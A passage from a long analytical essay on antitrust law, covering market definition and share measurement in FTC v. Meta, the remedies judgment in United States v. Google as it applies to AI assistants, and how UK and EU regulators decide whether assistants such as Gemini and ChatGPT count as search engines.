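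The FTC raised the Cellophane fallacy, arguing that users looked ready to leave only because Meta had already loaded its apps with advertising. Boasberg's first answer, that advertising had too small an effect to matter much, is a good one. Facebook users who downloaded TikTok used Facebook 17% to 26% less, while removing every advertisement raised use by only 7%. He also said that the fallacy is a risk only if Meta is a monopolist, which the FTC had not shown. This second answer is nearly circular, because the market was being defined to find out whether Meta was one.

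### Choosing a unit for Meta's share

Boasberg then had to measure Meta's share of a market in which nobody pays. He preferred time spent to user numbers for several reasons. Most people use all the large apps, so counting users pushes every app towards the same share. A person who spends two minutes on Instagram and two hours on TikTok should not count equally for both. Time spent also determines how many advertisements a company can show, and the companies mostly track it. The main defect of measuring time is that watching a video takes longer than looking at a photograph, which exaggerates YouTube's importance.

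| Apps counted alongside Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and MeWe | Time | Monthly users | Daily users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok and YouTube | About 30% | – | – |
| TikTok only, by the FTC's expert | 54% | 59% | 62% |
| TikTok only, by outside data that Meta uses | 42% | – | 56% |

The unit of measurement changes the FTC expert's figures by at most eight percentage points. Changing the data source moves Meta's share of time by 12 points, and adding YouTube lowers the expert's figure by about 24 points. The choice between time and users therefore mattered less than the choice of which apps to include. Boasberg thought even the highest of these shares was too low to infer monopoly power, because US courts have generally wanted at least 70% to 80%.

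### The appeal

The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). The appeal challenges both the factual and legal basis of Boasberg's market analysis, and lawyers Koenig consulted for *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* (2026) expected it to have a hard time.

In a May brief, the American Antitrust Institute (2026) asks the D.C. Circuit to set the judgment aside, objecting that Boasberg treated Meta's experiments on diverted time as decisive. A group of economics professors also wants the court to reverse the judgment. Meta replied in August that Boasberg's factual findings are overwhelming, according to MLex's *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case* (2026), and the US Chamber of Commerce supports Meta. In October, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust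 Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the FTC had again asked the court to reinstate the case. The appeal is still pending.

The D.C. Circuit is also considering *United States v. Google*, and the two rulings are not easy to reconcile. Judge Mehta kept Amazon out of Google's market because it replaces a search engine for only one purpose, but Boasberg put YouTube in Meta's market even though it is a poor place to follow friends. The difference may be due to the evidence, since Boasberg had experiments in which users moved between the apps, while Mehta had studies suggesting that people use Google and Amazon together. But if the court approves Boasberg's emphasis on users' behaviour over differences between products, Google's opponents will find it harder to exclude AI assistants from the market merely because they work differently from search engines.

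### What carries over to AI assistants

Boasberg's preference for time does not carry over well to search. Social media companies can show more advertisements the longer people stay, but Google usually earns money when someone clicks, and a good answer may shorten a visit. Suppose a man spends ten minutes on Google and three other websites comparing phone plans, when ChatGPT could have settled the question in two minutes. A court that measured shares in minutes would make ChatGPT look like the smaller competitor because it was quicker.

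Counting minutes can also overstate an assistant's importance, because the total includes time spent on coding and writing that has little to do with search. An assistant may work on a task for an hour while the user is away, and it is not clear whose attention that hour should count as.

List's methods are more useful. Nearly everyone already uses Google, so a study of where people go without ChatGPT would find many of them there even if the two products had little in common. Dividing the results by earlier use, as List did, would correct for this. Outages would also be easy to study, because OpenAI could count its queries minute by minute whenever Google Search fails. However, people can postpone many questions for an hour, but would not postpone them indefinitely if Google got slightly worse.

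Google's spending and product changes resemble Meta's. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* that Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said in October 2026 that AI Mode earns less than ordinary search. Google is expanding AI Mode anyway, as Meta did with Reels. This suggests that Google takes assistants seriously, but that doesn't make them substitutes yet, as with Microsoft and Netscape.

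One argument that failed against Meta might work better against Google. The FTC compared Meta to a town's only supermarket after it starts selling pet food. The supermarket now competes with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries. Judge Boasberg rejected the comparison because users had been leaving for TikTok before Meta offered a similar product, suggesting that TikTok was also replacing friends' posts. Google, by contrast, could face strong competition from assistants for queries seeking explanations but very little for queries aimed at a particular website.

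### OpenAI's one-fifth claim

Adam Fry, OpenAI's consumer product lead for ChatGPT, said at a dinner the company hosted in New York on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly one-fifth of Google's volume. If Google has 100 queries for every 20 on ChatGPT, then in a market of only those two, Google's share is 100/120, or 83%, and ChatGPT's is 20/120, or 17%.

The arithmetic is clearer than what Fry counted. Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026) quotes him as counting every question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Ehsan quotes a broader definition that covers anything people would traditionally have used a search engine for. A Chinese summary of The Verge's coverage, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), adds that he left out definitions of terms and simple instructions.

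These definitions cover different prompts. Asking what "escrow" means fits the broad definition because people used to ask Google, but it doesn't fit the narrow one because ChatGPT can answer without searching the web. A request for a business plan may fit only the narrow definition, since ChatGPT may look up some facts for it but few people would have typed the request into Google. ChatGPT also searches the web for many prompts when the user hasn't asked it to, so a change in how often it does this would change OpenAI's count even if users behaved the same.

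Fry gave no figure for Google or source for one, and did not specify a time period or region. It is unclear whether a question that sets off several web searches counts once or several times. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT's search probably relies heavily on Microsoft's Bing, alongside OpenAI's own index, so a single question could be counted in both companies' totals.

Outside estimates are lower. Ahrefs, which sells web-traffic analysis tools, estimated in February that ChatGPT handled about 12% as many traditional search queries as Google. Another such firm, seoClarity, put the figure at 7.5%. Ahrefs got close to one-fifth only by comparing all 2.5 billion daily ChatGPT prompts from July 2025, including requests for code and essays, with about 13.7 billion daily Google searches. ChatGPT has grown since then, so Fry may still be right about November.

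Even if everyone agreed on the number of queries, one ChatGPT query may not equal one Google search. If each ChatGPT query replaces two Google searches, ChatGPT's 20 queries for every 100 Google searches count as 40, and Google's share falls to 71%. If people need two ChatGPT queries to do the work of one search, those 20 queries count as 10, and Google's share rises to 91%.

A market with only two companies is also artificial. If the other search engines still had the shares that Mehta found for 2020, they would add about 12 queries for every 100 on Google, and Google's share would be 76%. About 11 more per 100 from other companies' assistants would push it below 70%. Counting queries in Google's own Gemini app would raise it again. Taken at face value, OpenAI's figure therefore leaves Google's share within or just above the range in which US courts usually infer monopoly power, but close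 to falling below it.

### The same rivalry in other units

OpenAI's best-known figure is 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion in the previous two months. The total is probably sound, but the growth rate is hard to check because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already cited 1.2 billion on 29 September, and Ehsan notes that the company never dated the one-billion mark.

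User totals are a poor basis for market shares because they overlap heavily. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports a finding by the measurement company Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. If that held for all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users, about 1.14 billion would be counted once for each company, and only 60 million would use ChatGPT without Google. User totals also ignore how often people use each service, so someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week and Google fifty would count as one user of each.

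Counting sessions instead of queries can raise Google's share, while counting minutes can lower it. OpenAI's ratio of 100 Google queries to 20 ChatGPT queries gives Google 83%. If each Google query is a separate visit, and people ask ChatGPT four questions per conversation (an invented figure), Google has 100 sessions to ChatGPT's five, or 95%. If each Google visit lasts 20 seconds, the median in the evidence before Judge Mehta, and each ChatGPT conversation lasts five minutes (also invented), Google has 33 minutes to ChatGPT's 25, or 57%.

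Market shares are most lopsided when measured by revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $63.35 billion from "Search and other" in the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT's advertising revenue was running at a little over $1 billion a year, or roughly $0.25 billion a quarter.

| Unit | Google | ChatGPT | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-like queries | 83% | 17% | Fry's ratio, November 2026 |
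| Search-like queries | 89% | 11% | Ahrefs, February 2026 |
| Search-like queries | 93% | 7% | seoClarity |
| Searches and all prompts | 85% | 15% | Ahrefs, with prompts from July 2025 |
| Sessions | 95% | 5% | Fry's ratio and invented sessions |
| Minutes | 57% | 43% | Fry's ratio and invented sessions |
| Advertising revenue | 99.6% | 0.4% | Third quarter of 2026 |

The revenue row leaves out subscriptions. Including them would raise ChatGPT's revenue share, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the subscription fee is for search. For that share to match ChatGPT's 17% share of queries, OpenAI would have to earn nearly $13 billion a quarter from search-like questions.

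The right unit depends on whose choices are in dispute. Revenue is the natural starting point for a complaint that advertisers pay too much, and by that measure ChatGPT is still a very small alternative. Query counts are better when the complaint is that users get worse answers, because they include queries that bring in no revenue.

### Trends, candidate rivals and substitution

Attention metrics are most useful for tracking change over time, provided the method stays the same. In October 2024, the marketing researcher Rand Fishkin estimated that ChatGPT had 4.33% of search activity and Google 83.54%, as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) reported. That is about five ChatGPT prompts for every 100 Google searches; Fry's figure two years later was 20. Because Fishkin counted every prompt as a search but left out mobile apps, the two figures don't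 show that ChatGPT's share has quadrupled, though it has very probably grown a lot.

Investigators can also use usage counts to decide which companies to include in a proper test of substitution. Bing's share of search was about 3% in 2023, according to Microsoft's chief executive, and the journalist who interviewed Fry puts it at 5% now. On any of the recent estimates, ChatGPT handles more search-like queries than Bing, so an economist who measured diversion from Google to Bing but not to ChatGPT would leave out the larger service. The list needs regular updating because usage shifts. In February, Nolan (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* that Gemini was catching up with ChatGPT.

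None of these counts can show that one service is taking users from another. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that its queries were growing at the fastest annual rate in five years. Suppose Google goes from 100 queries to 110 while ChatGPT goes from 5 to 20. Google's share of the two falls from 95% to 85%, although people are using it more. The shares are the same whether people are asking ChatGPT questions they would otherwise have asked Google or questions they would never have typed into a search engine. In the first case, Google would have grown even faster without ChatGPT.

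## Fixing a remedy when the market has changed since the verdict

In a monopoly trial, the judge examines what a company did in the past. If the company loses, the judge must then decide what it has to do for the next several years, and the market may have changed since the trial. In *United States v. Google*, Judge Mehta heard evidence on remedies in spring 2025, about a year and a half after the trial. No trial witness had described AI assistants as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did.

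A remedy designed for the old market may come too late to matter, or may burden a company that is already losing its power. But if the judge relies on new products to restore competition and they don't, the company keeps what it gained by breaking the law.

As the US Department of Justice notes in its appeal brief, the D.C. Circuit set four aims for antitrust remedies in its 2001 Microsoft decision. The judge must free the market from the unlawful conduct, end the illegal monopoly, take away what the company gained from its violation, and prevent practices likely to create a monopoly in the future. The last aim allows a judge to consider products that did not exist when the company broke the law.

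### What Judge Mehta found about AI assistants

In his remedies opinion of 2 September 2025, Judge Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that assistants and search engines overlap only partly. Executives from Google and OpenAI both described the relationship as a Venn diagram. People asked both for information, but they also used assistants to write code and create images. They rarely used assistants to reach a particular website or, at that time, to shop. Mehta concluded that assistants were "not yet close to replacing" search engines.

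Judge Mehta considered AI assistants a potential threat to Google's dominance because, like search engines, they can answer questions on almost any subject. In 2024 he had treated that range as a defining feature of general search.

Eddy Cue, an Apple executive who testified for Google, gave the best-known evidence. He said Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he attributed the fall to AI apps. When a lawyer asked who could seriously compete to be Safari's default, he named Perplexity and OpenAI and said he didn't think the existing search engines could do it. He also said AI apps had to improve before they could compete with Google.

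The Safari figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It covers one browser, so it would also fall if iPhone users switched to Google's own app for searches. Apple also had a reason to play up the competition, since the government wanted to stop Google from paying it for default placement in Safari.

By contrast, Google's own figures showed that its US searches had risen by 1.5 to 2% since it introduced AI Overviews in 2024, and Mehta concluded that the feature had potentially strengthened Google's position. People may have searched more for other reasons, though. The overall rise is compatible with a fall in Safari searches, because Google can gain more searches elsewhere than it loses there. A Google executive also testified that the company tracked whether the Gemini app was taking queries from Google Search, and that the app wasn't doing so to a significant degree.

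None of this is an estimate of diversion, but Mehta didn't need one because he was not redrawing the market. He only had to decide whether assistants were similar enough to search engines, and enough of a threat to Google, to belong in the remedy.

### Chrome and the payments for defaults

The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser, whose default setting accounts for 20% of US searches, but he refused. Before ordering a company to sell part of its business, a court in the D.C. Circuit needs clearer evidence that the company's unlawful conduct caused its dominance than it needs for a milder remedy. Mehta found that Google's quality, investment and brand had also contributed to its dominance, and that Google had not used its ownership of Chrome to impose any illegal restraint.

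A sale of Chrome also faced practical objections. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, the only country the case covered. The browser relies on Google's systems for sign-in, data storage and security, so Mehta expected it to get worse under a new owner. The plaintiffs' economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that a sale would shift only about 7% of the market from Google to its rivals.

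Mehta also rejected a plan under which Google might have had to sell Android if competition had not increased substantially within five years. The plaintiffs offered no evidence that a sale was feasible, and even Chipty said the plan "seemed to go too far".

AI had little to do with Mehta's decisions to leave Chrome and Android with Google, because his main reasons would have applied even without ChatGPT.

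AI mattered more to Mehta's decision on payments. The government wanted to stop Google from paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its products the default. Mehta accepted that a ban might bring a "much-needed thaw" to the market. But he thought it would hurt the companies that receive the money, in some cases severely, and might lead to worse or more expensive phones and browsers. He also cited a study that suggested a ban would cut Google's market share significantly but leave consumers worse off, because most of them prefer Google. The study did not measure the long-term benefits of more competition.

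Mehta recognised that allowing the payments could weaken his other remedies. According to the US Department of Justice, his only answer was the "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution" now that AI companies were competing for it. This hope had some basis, because he had found that AI developers could raise money easily. OpenAI had recently raised $40 billion. But Google could pay for distribution from its profits rather than investors' money.

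### How the judgment reaches assistants

Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the *Final Judgment* (2025) on 5 December. The two sides had disagreed about which AI products it should cover. The government proposed covering any product that uses generative AI, which would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Google proposed several narrower categories.

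In the accompanying opinion, the US District Court for the District of Columbia settled on a definition that covers products whose principal functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics using publicly available information. Gemini and ChatGPT meet that definition, but an AI photo editor does not. The definition does not depend on whether users would switch between the product and Google Search.

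#### Limits on distribution deals

Google may still pay a phone maker such as Samsung to install Gemini and make it the default assistant. On phones sold in the United States, however, it may not:

- refuse to license its Play app store unless Samsung installs Gemini;
- pay Samsung to keep ChatGPT or another rival assistant off its phones;
- make payment for one placement depend on another, for example by paying for Gemini only if Samsung also installs Chrome;
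- sign a placement deal that lasts more than a year.

Similar rules cover browser developers, including Apple, whose contracts must also allow them to promote rival search engines and assistants.

Google was already making long deals for Gemini. An agreement with Samsung that began in January 2025 was to last three years and then extend automatically for a fourth. Google paid Samsung for a new phone only if Samsung preinstalled the Gemini app and made Gemini respond to a long press of the side button and to "Hey Google". The judgment rules out a deal of that length in the United States.

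Some of Google's older contracts also restricted rival assistants. Only weeks before the remedies hearing, Google wrote to three Android partners to waive terms that limited how freely they could preinstall and promote those assistants. So Mehta had good reason to think Google might use the same methods for assistants that it had used for search.

#### Data and search results for qualified competitors

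Google must also share data and search results with "qualified competitors". To qualify, a company must meet security standards, agree to audits and pose no risk to US national security. It must also show that it plans to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for general search or search text advertising.

Mehta added the words "or with" himself. The plaintiffs' draft required a plan to compete *in* those markets, and he thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity might not meet that requirement because their products do much more than search.

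A company has to requalify every year. Google had warned that a company could get the data by claiming it meant to compete, and then drop the plan. Mehta agreed this was a risk but expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily.

A qualified competitor can get two sets of data from Google at marginal cost, the extra cost to Google of supplying them. The first lists the pages in Google's search index, with each page's address, the times Google first saw and last crawled it, and a spam score. This list could help a rival decide which pages to crawl, but the rival must still collect the pages itself.

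The second set is the user data behind two Google systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. Google must provide it at least twice, with privacy protections, but may withhold its algorithms and ranking signals. The data is relevant to assistants as well as search engines because Google grounds Gemini's answers with a fast version of search based on RankEmbed.

Under the syndication remedy, Google must also supply rivals with live search results and text advertisements to show their own users. Each licence lasts five years, on financial terms no worse than other customers get. In the first year, a rival can use Google's results for up to 40% of its US queries. The limit falls each year to push rivals to build their own search technology.

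Syndication covers only queries from human users in the United States and excludes "synthetic queries". That exclusion could matter a great deal for assistants, which often turn a user's prompt into search queries the user never typed.

OpenAI has a direct interest in these remedies and has filed an amicus brief in the appeal. Google had declined its request for a partnership to ground ChatGPT's answers. Nick Turley, a ChatGPT executive, testified that poor quality from outside search providers had led OpenAI to build its own index.

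### What has taken effect

In his September ruling, Mehta said the judgment would take effect 60 days after he entered it, which was 3 February 2026, and would last six years. In US federal courts, an appeal doesn't suspend an injunction unless a judge grants a stay.

The limits on Google's contracts needed little preparation. The US Department of Justice wrote in October 2026 that, under the judgment, Google could not require exclusivity but could still pay for defaults.

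The other remedies take longer to set up. Google must provide the index data within 30 days after a company qualifies. For the user data, the government must first choose privacy safeguards with help from a five-expert Technical Committee, and Google then has up to six months to build the system. Syndication also required the government and the committee to draft a standard licence.

These steps could lead to further disputes. Google has told the trial court that the government and the states want measures that go beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Mehta expected the data sharing to take years to have much effect on competition, even without delays.

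### Google's case against helping AI companies

On appeal, Google says that if it had broken the law, it would accept an order to stop the unlawful conduct, but it opposes sharing data and search results with anyone. It argues that Judge Mehta never worked out how much of its market share came from the unlawful contracts. It says the remedy should be milder if a judge is 80% sure that the contracts won Google 5% of the market than if he is 80% sure that they won it 45%.

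The US Department of Justice replies that nobody can reconstruct how search would have developed over more than a decade without the contracts. It argues that the company that created this uncertainty should bear the risk, and that a remedy should be more severe when there is stronger evidence that the conduct helped preserve the monopoly. Google's example shows a weakness in that standard, since strong evidence of an effect doesn't show that the effect was large. But if courts required an exact figure, they could rarely do more than order the conduct to stop, and the effect would be hardest to measure for the longest-lasting monopolies.

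Google also has a narrower argument against sharing with AI companies. It says their products were outside the search market, its contracts could not have harmed them because they didn't exist when the lawsuit began, and they have succeeded without help. Mehta himself had found intense competition among AI companies. In December 2024, OpenAI estimated its US share at about 85% and Gemini's at 7%. In March 2025, Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and the Gemini app 140 million.

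These figures show that Google did not dominate assistants, but AI companies may still need search data. People use ChatGPT heavily for writing and coding, where Google's data would help little. OpenAI's trouble with outside search providers suggests that good search results were harder for it to get. The government argues that AI companies lack users' search data, just as a new search engine would.

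#### The Microsoft precedent

Both sides rely on the later stages of the Microsoft case. In 2002, the trial court extended the remedy beyond middleware such as the Netscape browser by ordering Microsoft to disclose technical information to makers of server software, which the original finding had not covered. The court had considered whether such products could work like middleware and had a reasonable chance of weakening Microsoft's hold on the market. The D.C. Circuit upheld this part of the remedy in 2004.

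Mehta applied the same test and decided that assistants met it. He contrasted them with technology from a company called Branch. The plaintiffs had described that technology as an innovation that Google's contracts held back, but he rejected the claim in 2024, partly because Branch's chief executive said its product did not overlap with web search.

Google says the comparison with the Microsoft case fails because helping middleware could have strengthened rival operating systems, which were in the same market as Windows. It argues that helping OpenAI will not make Bing or DuckDuckGo a stronger competitor.

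One of the government's two answers is that assistants may lead people to search engines, as Microsoft's Copilot might lead them to Bing. This is not very convincing, because Mehta found that the Gemini app sent little traffic to Google Search, and one witness testified that sending traffic to Bing was not Copilot's purpose.

The second answer is better. The government argues that if assistants can threaten Google directly, there is more reason to include them than there was to include middleware, which could only help other companies threaten it. When someone asks ChatGPT a question instead of Google, Google loses some power over that person even if the law puts the two products in different markets. How much power it loses depends on the diversion ratio, which nobody has measured well.

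The government also accuses Google of inconsistency, because Google itself proposed limits on its Gemini contracts in the trial court. But a court can reasonably require more evidence for data sharing, which gives other companies something they did not have before, than for contract limits, which stop Google from repeating its conduct with a new product.

### Whether to wait for AI to bring competition

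Critics think Mehta's ruling was too lenient on Google. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) argues that the remedies don't match the severity of the violations and leave Google with its competitive weapons. His employer, the Open Markets Institute, filed a brief supporting the government.

Critics can draw a more specific objection from Mehta's own findings. He found that no rival had taken market share from Google and no new competitor had entered the search market. Microsoft believed that AI had helped Bing close the quality gap on desktop computers, but no additional company had made Bing its default. Mehta used these facts to explain why banning exclusive contracts would not be enough to restore competition. They seem to be equally strong evidence against relying on AI companies to outbid Google.

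The government has appealed the decision on payments, relying on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about du Pont, the company in the cellophane case. Du Pont had unlawfully acquired a large block of General Motors stock. The trial judge refused to order a sale because it would hurt innocent shareholders, and instead ordered du Pont to pass the stock's voting rights to them. The Supreme Court ordered a sale, holding that a remedy must first be effective and that judges can consider hardship to others only when choosing between effective remedies.

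The US Department of Justice argues that Mehta considered the harm to phone makers and browser developers without first deciding whether the judgment would work if the payments continued. The brief also says he left one of the original harms in place. He found in 2024 that Google's payments, which came to 17.5% of Apple's operating profit, discouraged Apple from building its own search engine, and Google can still make them. The states, which also want a ban, argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

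The government seems to have the stronger legal argument, provided the *du Pont* rule applies as broadly as it claims. Mehta relied on a private merger case in which the court weighed the benefits of a remedy against the hardship it would cause, but private plaintiffs can seek protection only against their own losses, while the government sues on behalf of the public. Winning this point would not guarantee a ban, because the government asks only that Mehta reconsider the question under the right test.

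Defenders of a cautious remedy argue that judges are bad at predicting how technology will develop. Mehta wrote that looking into the future was "not exactly a judge's forte". Google cites the Supreme Court's warning in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) that judges make poor central planners. Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp, whose treatise on antitrust law US courts often cite, accept that aggressive remedies are unnecessary when new technology makes the existing system obsolete.

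This is a good argument against a drastic step such as forcing Google to sell Chrome, which would be very hard to reverse. It is less persuasive on the payments, because Mehta had to make a prediction whichever way he ruled. By allowing them, he relied on AI companies to win distribution against a richer rival. A court could also lift a payment ban that caused too much harm, though some browser developers might not survive long enough to benefit.

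ChatGPT's growth since the hearing supports both sides to some extent. ChatGPT grew while Google was still free to pay for defaults, so a new kind of product can grow without controlling them. But Google says its search queries are growing too. The success of assistants doesn't mean that a new search engine could grow without defaults, or that Google has lost its power over people who still search.

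Mehta said he might reconsider the payments later, but he did not decide what the government would have to prove. Google says circumstances must have changed. The government thinks it should be enough to show that the judgment is failing to restore competition. The difference could matter because the judgment could fail even if circumstances stayed the same. The government also worries about the delay, since Google could use the payments to secure the best positions for Gemini while people are still choosing an assistant.

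### Member of the market, future entrant or part of the remedy

These arguments often run together three questions about a product, and the answers have different consequences.

| Status | Question | Example | Effect on Google's market share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member of the market | Would enough users switch to it now to constrain Google? | Bing | Its queries count in the total |
| Future entrant | Could its maker offer a substitute later? | Apple, if it built a search engine | None until it enters |
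| Covered by the remedy | Could it weaken the monopoly, or could Google repeat its conduct with it? | ChatGPT and Gemini | None |

The judgment covers ChatGPT, and OpenAI may also enter the search market later as it improves its index. Evidence from late 2026 might show that ChatGPT is already in that market, but Mehta did not test this. A lawyer therefore can't cite his description of assistants as a "competitive threat" as grounds for adding ChatGPT's queries to the market and reducing Google's share.

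Google's narrower objection on appeal is to sharing data with companies that neither offer a search engine nor seek to. Even before Mehta added "or with", the plaintiffs' definition of a competitor included potential entrants. If the D.C. Circuit upholds data sharing but removes those words, OpenAI could still try to qualify by showing that it plans to compete in general search. A company that wants search data only to improve its assistant's answers would find it much harder to qualify.

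## Deciding whether an AI assistant is a search engine under UK and EU rules

Judge Mehta could include ChatGPT in his remedy without deciding whether it belonged in the search market. UK and EU regulators can often avoid that question too, by checking whether a product fits a category in their newer laws.

UK and EU regulators decided whether AI assistants count as search engines three times between October 2025 and August 2026, and the results look inconsistent. Google's Gemini assistant is outside Google's search business under UK law, but an assistant that searches the web can count as a search engine under two EU laws.

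### Why the UK covers AI Mode but not Gemini

On 10 October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in general search and the advertising sold alongside it. The designation lasts five years and allows the CMA to impose rules of conduct. It is not a finding of wrongdoing. The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) defines general search as returning information on any subject by searching the web, with or without other sources.

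The CMA then had to decide which Google products fit that description. Under its guidance, it looks at how a company offers each product and how people use it, and does not need to define a market or assess rivals. Google asked the CMA to limit the description to services whose "primary purpose" is to search the web, but the CMA refused. That limit would almost always have excluded an assistant that people used mainly for writing, however many searches it ran.

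The CMA could easily classify AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of Google Search, because both are built into it and Google agreed that they belonged there. No respondent to either of the CMA's consultations asked to exclude them. Foxglove, a campaign group, welcomed the inclusion of AI Overviews but thought they belonged to a separate product market, a question the CMA did not have to settle.

Gemini was harder to classify. When the investigation began in January 2025, the CMA proposed to cover the assistant whenever it used Google Search's infrastructure. It changed its mind after Google explained that Gemini grounds its answers in search results in only a minority of cases, and that it combines those results with other material to compose an original answer. The CMA concluded that Gemini is a user of Google Search in these cases. The designation covers the results Google Search supplies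 to Gemini, but not the assistant itself.

In screenshots the CMA took in June 2025, Gemini displayed a Google Search icon while it worked, and clicking "More" under one answer opened Google's ordinary results page. The CMA accepted that Gemini was at least an "access point" to search. But it did not include Gemini, just as it did not include the Chrome browser and Google's smart speakers, which are also access points.

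One weakness in this reasoning is that AI Mode also uses a Gemini model to compose answers from search results, so composing answers can't be what separates it from the Gemini assistant. The remaining differences are mostly in how Google presents and sells them. AI Mode is a tab in Google Search, while Gemini has its own app, brand and subscriptions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warned the CMA that Google could change several of these features fairly easily.

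The CMA did not cover Gemini, though it could have covered some uses and not others, as it did with Programmable Search Engine, a Google tool for adding a search box to a website. That tool is covered when the website's owner sets it to search the whole web, but not when it searches only the owner's site, as on the UK government's gov.uk. Several publishers and a group of economists including Fiona Scott Morton wanted Gemini covered, while the consumer group Which? agreed with leaving it out.

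### The UK evidence on how people use assistants

The CMA's other reason for excluding Gemini was that few people seemed to use assistants for search. In June 2025, ChatGPT received one to two billion queries in the UK, which was 10 to 15% of the number Google Search received, up from less than 5% the previous December. (The CMA published many figures as ranges to protect confidential data.) Elsewhere in the decision, the CMA put all assistants together at 5 to 10% of Google's volume and did not explain the difference.

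OpenAI told the CMA that ChatGPT used a web search to answer, or "grounded", 5 to 10% of its UK queries in June 2025, up from 1 to 2% in September 2024. Combining the ranges puts ChatGPT's grounded queries at between 0.5% and 1.5% of Google's volume. With Perplexity and Meta AI added, the total was under 5%. When the CMA added only the assistants' grounded queries to those on ordinary search engines, Google's share stayed above 90% throughout the ten months it examined.

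Counting grounded queries is a doubtful way to measure how much assistants substitute for search. It would have missed nearly all of the substitution that Padilla and colleagues found in 2023, when most assistants could not yet search the web. The count also depends on how often developers make their assistants search, and the CMA expected the grounded share of queries to grow because developers would make them search more often.

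The usage figures may also be out of date. If OpenAI's later claim to have reached a fifth of Google's search volume is roughly right for Britain, the CMA could no longer call this kind of use "very low".

The CMA also commissioned a survey that asked smartphone owners about four kinds of search: finding a particular website, a product to buy, simple information and less simple information. For at least one of these, 17% said they would most often use an assistant, while 97% said the same of a search engine. Respondents used assistants most for less simple information, with 17% using them frequently or most often, compared with between 5% and 9% for the other three tasks.

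In separate interviews, assistant users said they still used search engines, often to check an answer or reach a website. The interviewers avoided the word "search" and let participants interpret the tasks themselves, so participants may have had different activities in mind. Some didn't distinguish between searching and writing. For example, a user might ask for a CV template and then for help filling it in.

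OpenAI and Perplexity told the CMA that they competed with Google's search products, while Anthropic and Mistral said that they themselves did not. The CMA accepted Anthropic's answer and left Claude out of its usage figures.

The CMA also used the same evidence to assess, as the law requires, whether Google's market power would last. Google complained that the CMA had underestimated competition from assistants. The CMA called them "an emerging competitive threat" but only "a limited alternative" to Google Search. It pointed out that Google showed AI Overviews for more queries than ChatGPT received in total. Seven of the 11 investor reports it reviewed suggested that Google was well placed to respond.

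### Whether the CMA has reconsidered Gemini

The CMA promised to hold a public consultation before adding Gemini to the designation, although the law does not require one. It said it might reconsider whether to include Gemini if people used it more for search or in new ways, or if Google connected it more closely to its search engine. The CMA rejected Google's request that it reopen the question only if key circumstances changed, for example if Gemini both shared Google Search's branding, access and revenue model and became the leading assistant.

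Any such change would cover only the parts of Gemini that people use for general search or search advertising. The CMA would need a new investigation to regulate AI assistants as a separate activity. It said that its decision on Gemini did not imply that other assistants fall outside general search.

On 28 January 2026 the CMA opened a consultation on proposed conduct requirements, the rules Google would have to follow, and it published the responses on 18 March. As of 21 March, the CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, listed no consultation on Gemini. The Gemini app has grown quickly since the 2025 decision, which strengthens the case for the CMA to review Gemini again.

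The CMA still has some authority over Gemini because the law lets it impose requirements to stop Google from using its power in search to favour another product.

### The EU decision on Google's search data

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to share data with rival search engines on fair terms. The data covers what people search for, which results they see and where they click. Google is the only gatekeeper designated for online search engines, according to *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), a legal commentary on the Commission's draft measures.

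Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but its privacy filters removed at least 90% of distinct queries. The trade publication PPC Land, which examined most of the Commission's reasoning, reports that the data was four and a half months old on average when a buyer received it. Only one company took a licence, and it got just a small sample.

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission adopted a decision specifying what data Google must share and with whom. The decision is binding, but it does not find that Google broke the law and imposes no fine. One of the main disputes was whether AI assistants could receive the data at all.

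Google's parent, Alphabet, argued that AI assistants were virtual assistants, a separate category from search engines in the Digital Markets Act. It said people used them for a different purpose and that they could not handle navigational queries.

The Commission relied on a 2019 EU regulation, which defines an online search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject in any form, and that returns results in any format. The Commission read "any subject" to mean the topic of the query, not the user's purpose. Because results can be in any format, a written answer counts as a result just as a list of links does.

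The Commission also said assistants could handle navigational queries. They include links in their answers or provide them when asked, and a user can tell one to return a site's main link whenever the prompt is just a name, though few people are likely to do so. Shi and colleagues found that people go on to outside sites far less often from ChatGPT than from Google. That finding would matter in a market case, but it matters much less here because a service meets the definition if it *can* search the web in this way.

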